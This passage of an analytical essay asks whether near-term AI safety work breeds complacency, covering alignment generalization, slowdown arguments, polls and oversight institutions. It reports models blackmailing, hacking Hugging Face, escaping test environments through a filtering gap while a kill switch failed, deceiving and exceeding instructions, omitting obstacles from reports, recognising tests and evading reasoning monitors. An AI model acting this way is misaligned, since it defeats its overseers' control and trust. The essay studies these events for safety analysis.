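*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence that safety methods can carry over to larger models. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But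 the agents worked on faults that public benchmarks can already measure, and a larger model is not necessarily able to conceal its faults.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one expert's summary of many efforts, whereas Kutasov and colleagues measured a few. The two accounts are compatible, because some of the training in those experiments also failed to carry over, and researchers still have to find out by trial which training will.

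Lindsey also describes a safety method that gets weaker as models improve. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to look for bad intentions, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team has moved from trying to understand models completely to work that should help within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Smith and his co-authors explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

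During the incidents of summer 2026, training that had nearly eliminated blackmail in fictional scenarios did not stop Mythos 5 from acting against real people in a cybersecurity test. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had used their training techniques on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, which presumably includes Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. Its testing had therefore taught it something true about stronger models, but it had not yet learned how to fix the faults.

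C3 is therefore too sweeping if it means that we can learn nothing about later systems from today's successes. Some fixes carry over to new situations and to somewhat larger models. No experiment has yet shown that they carry over to a model that could defeat its developers, which is the kind that matters for long-term risk.

### Slowing down now or later

If the most useful lessons come from more capable models, it matters at what stage researchers get time to learn them. Christiano argued that holding back work like RLHF would create an overhang, meaning unused potential that later allows a sudden jump. People would underestimate AI for longer and invest less in it, then scale it up quickly from a lower starting point once they discovered what it could do. He therefore preferred that training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since developers who had been spending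 only $1 billion could still quickly increase their spending tenfold.

He also expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, because those systems would show the failures worth studying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back a technique gives safety researchers six extra months now, but faster progress later leaves them with two fewer months near dangerous systems. If all months are equally useful, they gain four months overall. But if a month near dangerous systems is as useful as five months today, losing two of them is equivalent to losing ten of today's months, which outweighs the six gained.

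The size of an overhang depends on what slows down. If developers withhold a technique that makes models useful, chips and other technical advances keep accumulating, and someone can combine them with the technique later. A limit on chip production, by contrast, leaves no stock of chips to catch up with. The overhang argument is therefore a stronger objection to withholding useful alignment work than to limiting chip production.

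### Work that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, doubts that the late months will be long enough. He thinks some alignment research needs years of thought, however many researchers work on it. People who defend research that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more are therefore, in his view, comparing the wrong quantities.

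His simplified model supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces. Researchers can work on all four at once, but adding people doesn't shorten any of them, so they still take 25 years.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the slow work will take 25 years. A project completes all 900 person-years of shareable work at once, which is 90% of the necessary research, but it also brings AGI two years closer. AGI now arrives after 24 years, one year before the slow work is finished.

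The table extends the example to other dates and two workforce sizes. It assumes that a fixed number of people do the shareable work and four others do the slow work.

| AGI due in | 40 people, no project | 40 people, with project | 20 people, no project | 20 people, with project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 26 years | In time | Too late | Too late | Too late |
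| 35 years | In time | In time | Too late | In time |
| 50 years | In time | In time | In time | In time |

Suppose AGI is due in 35 years. Forty people would finish the work that can be divided among them in 22.5 years without the project, so they would not need the time it saves. Twenty people would take 45 years without the project, but with it they would finish before AGI arrives. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on his belief that the bottleneck is the work that can't be divided.

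The size of the speed-up matters as well. In the model, a two-year speed-up turns success into failure only if AGI was due between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year span that included those two years, the chance that the speed-up would cause failure would be at most 10%. For a speed-up of eight weeks, the upper end of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, it would be at most 0.8%, and for one week about 0.1%. Even a 0.1% chance is serious if failure means extinction, but practical work could plausibly reduce the risk by more than that.

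Soares based his belief that alignment research takes a long time on the history of mathematics and physics. He doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields often build on subtly mistaken ideas until a new generation, trained in the old techniques, finds a better starting point. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argued, five years of intense effort at the end will not be enough. He expected at most a handful of years to remain after the first rudimentary AGI.

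He classified observing how today's models behave as mostly shareable work, and developing a theory of minds and goals as mostly slow work. Chen and colleagues' results support part of this view. If AI agents can fix measurable faults cheaply, that kind of work is unlikely to be what holds alignment back.

But the model treats the two kinds of work as separate, and Christiano's case for practical work rests largely on their being connected. Experiments can show that a theory is mistaken years before a new generation of researchers would have abandoned it. In the 26-year example, the project would do no harm if its results shortened the slow work from 25 years to 24. A commenter on Soares's essay asked how anyone would turn abstract guidelines into instructions that an AI system could follow. Answering that may require practical experience. Nobody has measured how much experiments shorten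 conceptual work, and another commenter warned that this uncertainty lets researchers conclude that whatever they are doing is good on balance.

### How long a lesson stays useful

Rapid growth in capability leaves developers less time to apply what they learn. METR measures capability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had by then reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

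| Time taken to apply a lesson | Growth in time horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

Claude 4 showed the blackmail problem. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the first model to which it applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why*, about six months later, and published the details about six months after that. At the current pace, a company that waited for publication would be applying the techniques to models that could handle tasks ten times as long as Claude 4 could.

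The growth rate of METR's time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that equals about four months of progress. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

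Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for a model released ten weeks earlier, though the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

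A time horizon also measures only part of what matters to Soares's argument. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these weaknesses persist, AI will speed up capability research and the shareable part of alignment research more than the slow conceptual part.

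Capability research may already be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finthat capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In Soares's model, doubling the speed of capability research would cut the time to AGI from 26 years to 13. The slow work would then have to go about 1.9 times as fast to finish in time, and speeding up only the shareable work would not help.

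Christiano now wants AI companies to slow down, pausing progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano told Patel that, at the current pace, there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

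This fits his earlier argument. He had opposed giving up useful alignment work to gain time early, when he thought extra time was least useful, and a pause now would gain time close to dangerous systems. A pause could still create an overhang. If companies kept buying chips without improving their algorithms, they would resume with more computing power than when they stopped.

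## Whether attention to present problems displaces concern about later ones

Premise C4 of the complacency chain is that people who take comfort from today's safety successes prepare less for catastrophe, or permit more, than they should. Near-term work could also weaken preparation without comforting anyone. Voters, funders and researchers have limited time and money, so spending them on present problems might leave less for later ones. This is called the crowding-out claim. Some people make the reverse claim, that attention to later problems leaves less for present ones.

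### A complaint from both sides

Some people who fear catastrophe worry that biased algorithms and offensive chatbots take up attention that the risk of extinction deserves. The more familiar complaint is the opposite, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

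Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticise longtermism on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group. They define longtermism as the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. They object that the 1% is a personal judgement, unlike the odds of a coin toss. They add that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their business. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

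This explains how a committed longtermist would rank the two kinds of harm, but not how many people with money or power reason that way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of the complaint into two steps, in which talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, and these would have to distract people from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and companies still watch closely for immediate harms that could damage their brands. The reverse complaint, that near-term problems draw attention away from long-term ones, needs the same kind of support. Even if near-term problems get a lot of attention, long-term ones might have got no more without them.

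### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested AlgorithmWatch's position in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

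Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability that a change this large would arise by chance, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

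| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
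| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in May, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall did not recur in June. The June experiment differed in that it had no British participants and asked everyone about every statement instead of one picked at random. But it was larger, and its results imply that any average fall in the rated impact or likelihood of immediate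 harms was probably smaller than 0.2 points.

British opinion in 2023 fits this result. During that year's AI Safety Summit, when the news was full of warnings about AI's risk to human survival, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of that risk when AI came up. Half thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures had hardly changed since an earlier survey.

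However, ratings are a limited test of whether one concern displaces another, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, while an editor with one front page or a foundation with one budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions that set agendas, fund research or regulate.

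C4 also depends on the reverse effect, that attention to present problems lowers concern about catastrophe. This could happen even if talk of catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about present problems. Participants thought AI was much less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm, and a weaker worry may be easier to displace. Data from the group that read headlines about immediate dangers could test this, but Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no estimate of how those headlines affected ratings of existential risk. Their data are published, so someone else could calculate the effect.

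Even that calculation would test crowding out, not complacency, because the participants read about harms and the complacency chain starts from safety successes. A direct test of C4 would show some people news of a safety success, such as a chatbot refusing to help design a virus, and then ask whether they supported limits on more powerful models.

Polls are only weak evidence of whether today's AI products reassure people. YouGov (2023) found in April of that year that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov found 43% in November, and a survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* found 36% in late 2024. Nearly two years of increasingly polished chatbots may have reassured some people, but the fall could equally have happened because the warnings of spring 2023 had dropped out of the news.

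In comparisons between groups, however, people more familiar with AI were more worried about it, the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity bred complacency. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were worried about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more worried than average, at 49%. This may be because people who take an interest in AI both use it more and read more about its dangers.

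### Money and people

Funding and working hours do force choices between near-term and long-term work. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered whether the two compete for media attention, funding and talent. She described funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", arguing that much of the money for research on advanced AI came from donors who cared about that problem in particular, such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. These donors were unlikely to pay for work that would not also apply to advanced systems, so ending long-term research would not have freed their money for problems like algorithmic bias.

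Krakovna also didn't think that work on present and long-term problems competed for people, since someone who cared most about social justice would probably study bias, and someone who cared most about the distant future would probably study superintelligence. Only media attention seemed scarce to her, and she was happy to give it up because coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist. She wished journalists would stop writing about superintelligence altogether and cover today's systems.

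Krakovna was answering researchers who called superintelligence a distraction, but if near-term and long-term work draw on separate funds and people, near-term work doesn't take resources from long-term work either. The separation is probably weaker now than in 2018. AI companies employ people on both, and a researcher who spends a month fixing a chatbot's refusals cannot spend that month on controlling a superintelligence. University research may still be closer to Krakovna's description, since Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authors stay within either safety or ethics.

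AlgorithmWatch thinks people focused on long-term risk get too much money and political access. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, and that its fellowship programme placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. Neither the money nor the access shows that present harms received less attention or funding as a result. If Krakovna was right about donors, little of the $336 million would otherwise have gone to fighting discrimination. The money also may not all have gone to long-term work, because alignment research includes work on current chatbots.

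A breakdown of budgets or staff would not by itself show whether near-term work displaces long-term work. Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers, 60 of them working on long-term risk, to 300, with 120 working on it. The long-term share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but twice as many people now work on long-term risk. Near-term work would have displaced long-term work only if some of the other 180 researchers would otherwise have worked on long-term risk.

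Working closely with current models has not reassured everyone who does it, as the August 2026 open letter from frontier AI staff shows. Those who signed may be more worried than their colleagues, though.

### The failures of summer 2026

If present problems crowd out fear of extinction, the events of summer 2026 could well have had that effect. The account in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, begins on 16 July with Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that OpenAI's agents had hacked. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some testing while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

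Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September then turned attention to human survival. Mills reported that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it was hard to accuse him of talking up their value. Huo (2026) wrote in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that the resignation and the Hugging Face hack together captured public attention.

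At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. After a summer of present failures, people were evidently still concerned about later risks. But comparing this figure with the 36% of late 2024 doesn't prove that concern surged, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker phrase than "will cause the end". People may also say they are concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely, simply because it would be so bad.

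Comparing similar questions over time is safer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures on public opinion about the pace of AI, as does AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives Quinnipiac's March result on everyday harm. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares responses about extinction from 2023 and 2026.

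| View | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (October 2026) | Pew Research Center, then AP |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Roser, then Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | YouGov |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | YouGov |

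General opinion of AI hardly changed over the summer. Small differences between pollsters mean little here. In May, before the incidents, 71% of YouGov's respondents answered "too fast" (YouGov, 2026), but YouGov's published answers leave out "not sure", which 16% of Pew's respondents chose.

Concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals, but over three years, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came after July. Conservatives also heard the news of escaping agents, and their concern did not change. Politics may explain part of the difference, and Democrats and Republicans also disagree about AI's dangers more generally. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Its headline suggests a recent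 increase, which is the best evidence in these polls that the summer's events had some effect.

Roser's comparison, published in November, covers five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. It is limited evidence of how people reacted to those events, because four of the surveys had finished by 19 July and only one took place after Coxon resigned. One of the four, by Pew Research Center (2026), found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since.

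### What else could have moved opinion

Americans had other reasons to dislike AI in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that their views of it had become less favourable, especially among young adults, who were more sceptical than before about its effect on jobs, among other things. According to Roser, the fieldwork for that survey ended on 11 May, two months before the Hugging Face story. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports rising concern about AI's effects on the environment and education, also especially among young adults. There were also nationwide protests against data centres in July.

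Warnings can also change public opinion without an accident. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* found that the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose ten points after experts issued a public statement on extinction in 2023. Coxon's post could have had a similar effect by itself, but it came within two months of the incidents, so polls taken in late September cannot distinguish its effect from theirs.

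These incidents were also unusually likely to make people think about catastrophe because, unlike a biased hiring program, an agent that breaks out of a test looks like a small version of losing control of AI. Yet even after the incidents, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

The failures of 2026 also do not test complacency directly. They suggest that frightening faults do not distract the public from the risk of extinction, but C4 is about what happens when the faults disappear. If developers fixed their agents and several quiet years followed, concern might fall as it did between 2023 and late 2024. Near-term work that exposes and publishes faults should therefore be less likely to breed complacency than work that quietly removes them.

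Whether people worry about AI may matter less than how they rank that worry against others. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken just before the summer's incidents, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. Concern about AI's present harms can't have been the main reason they ranked extinction low, because a voter worried about either could have named AI. Some may have counted job losses from AI as an economic issue, but most apparently gave priority to problems unrelated to AI.

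## What near-term work has built and whether it can slow dangerous development

Defenders of near-term safety work say it builds the institutions society will need to restrain dangerous AI. By late 2026 these included outside evaluators, company safety frameworks and a White House agreement on audits, all of which began with tests or rules for models that companies were about to sell. If the defenders are right, at least some of these institutions should be able to delay a dangerous project even when its developer wants to continue.

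### Evaluators who depend on cooperation

METR began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, which was one of its first jobs. Britain and the United States set up government institutes that November. The British one is now called AISI, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce.

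Testing bodies such as METR and AISI depend heavily on AI companies' cooperation. Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from METR's October assessment of the company, and it kept a recent Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing. An inspector with a legal right of access would not have had to accept either decision. Governments can act more forcefully. In June the White House made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, but the people who test models did not have that power.

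Outside testing of GPT-6 Astra revealed a reason to worry that OpenAI's own results did not. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in the company's alignment evaluations. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attempted more unauthorised attacks than Sol. The results could both be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. Outside testing improved what people knew about Astra but did not prevent OpenAI from releasing it.

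### A threshold that stopped some work

Safety frameworks have more direct power because the people who apply them run the companies. But those people can also rewrite them, and a pledge that a company can drop when rivals press on gives little protection in a race. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

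OpenAI's narrower rule, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, is not to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, which company leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

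In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

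OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was Critical. A rule that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger takes effect earlier than one that requires proof, which matters when tests are unreliable. The framework also dated from December 2023, when models were far from that level, so OpenAI did not have to invent a threshold while a valuable product was waiting for release.

OpenAI went further on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two main reasons, Astra's test results and the attack on Hugging Face, and said that rapid progress in its internal research had added to the urgency.

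A second training pause followed in September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and the kill switch failed. The table lists these decisions with OpenAI's later cancellation of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

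| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Evidence behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | Its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Internal tests could not rule out Critical cyber abilities |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, plus its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, the Astra results and rapid internal progress |
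| September | Training of its most powerful models | A research model escaped on 20 September |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model deceived people and exceeded its instructions |

In each case the evidence came from building or testing current models. This is good support for the defenders' claim, since nobody could have found these faults by theorising about superintelligence. Outside evaluators seem to have mattered less. In early August AISI had published its report of unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but OpenAI did not mention it among its reasons for slowing down.

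### How much the pauses slowed OpenAI

The pauses were short compared with the delays in models of a coordinated slowdown. In Gan's model, three racing labs choose a pace that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three delayed another month, that chance would fall to about 73%, and a two-week delay would lower it to about 74%. The benefit comes from safety research that continues during the delay. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to more secure systems, but it paused alone. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets part of the benefit.

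Anthropic did not immediately follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. About a month later, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Anthropic has since delayed a large training run. OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic, but so may Anthropic's own incidents and Coxon's resignation in the meantime.

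OpenAI's new monitoring will burden the company for longer than a two-week pause. Its monitoring previously focused on internal coding agents, long sessions and the training runs it considered most dangerous. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now covers all reinforcement learning and testing involving tools. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to conclusively rule out a problem; otherwise, they should pause the activity. At AISI in July, by contrast, the misconduct went undetected for three days.

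OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. This is an alignment tax with no benefit that customers would notice, so it counts against R1 as a claim about all near-term safety work. But OpenAI can resume paused experiments once they meet the new requirements, so the safeguards also help it continue research it would otherwise have had to stop. The safeguards could still make the company safer overall if it does not use them to justify much more dangerous experiments.

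Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes readers who asked what evidence the public would see that OpenAI had met its own standards. Some suspected marketing, and others thought a safety pause could become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid delay, because its quarterly operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But the same pressure would give it a reason to hide a disappointing result. An auditor with access to training records could tell whether a pause was really for safety, which readers usually can't judge from company announcements.

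### The cancelled model and its successor

The clearest decision to hold back came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed to the press that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

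OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. The fault was closely related to this selling point, because a model that works for longer without supervision has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. A safety test that only checked whether the model refused offensive requests would have missed the fault.

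The cancellation supports Dai's assumption that leaders hold a model back when they can see an unsolved problem, but the release of GPT-6 Astra counts against it. The two decisions suggest that leaders hold a model back only if the problem they see also looks serious enough to them, and they set that threshold themselves.

The delay was brief. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation and two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

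GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI had released publicly that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far. The framework therefore lets developers go ahead with models that cross a threshold, provided the safeguards are adequate. If the safeguards work, that is a reasonable way to release useful systems. But if developers can always conclude that their safeguards are good enough, the framework will delay each model by a few weeks without changing the overall direction. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting how capable the model was, but doubts that the precautions against self-improvement would be enough when it mattered most.

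### An accord about controls

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

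These are largely the methods that companies and evaluators had developed for current models. The accord extends them to companies with weaker traditions of safety work, which is something that leading by example had not reliably done. However, the commitments are voluntary and they initially had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with a government task force, which the White House announced on 3 December:

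- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the companies hire the auditors, the auditors may also hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing a client. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks before the first deadline, so the accord had not yet required an outside audit of the company's controls.

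The accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Its audits could still reduce risk by making companies take more care at the same speed. Basu (2026) is less generous, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### From audits to a limit

Amodei wants the law to place evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Pachocki favours binding rules. Both proposals would go further than the accord, and both need some way to check what rivals are doing. The figures OpenAI published in November were a small step in that direction, but a company that publishes its own figures can stop whenever it chooses.

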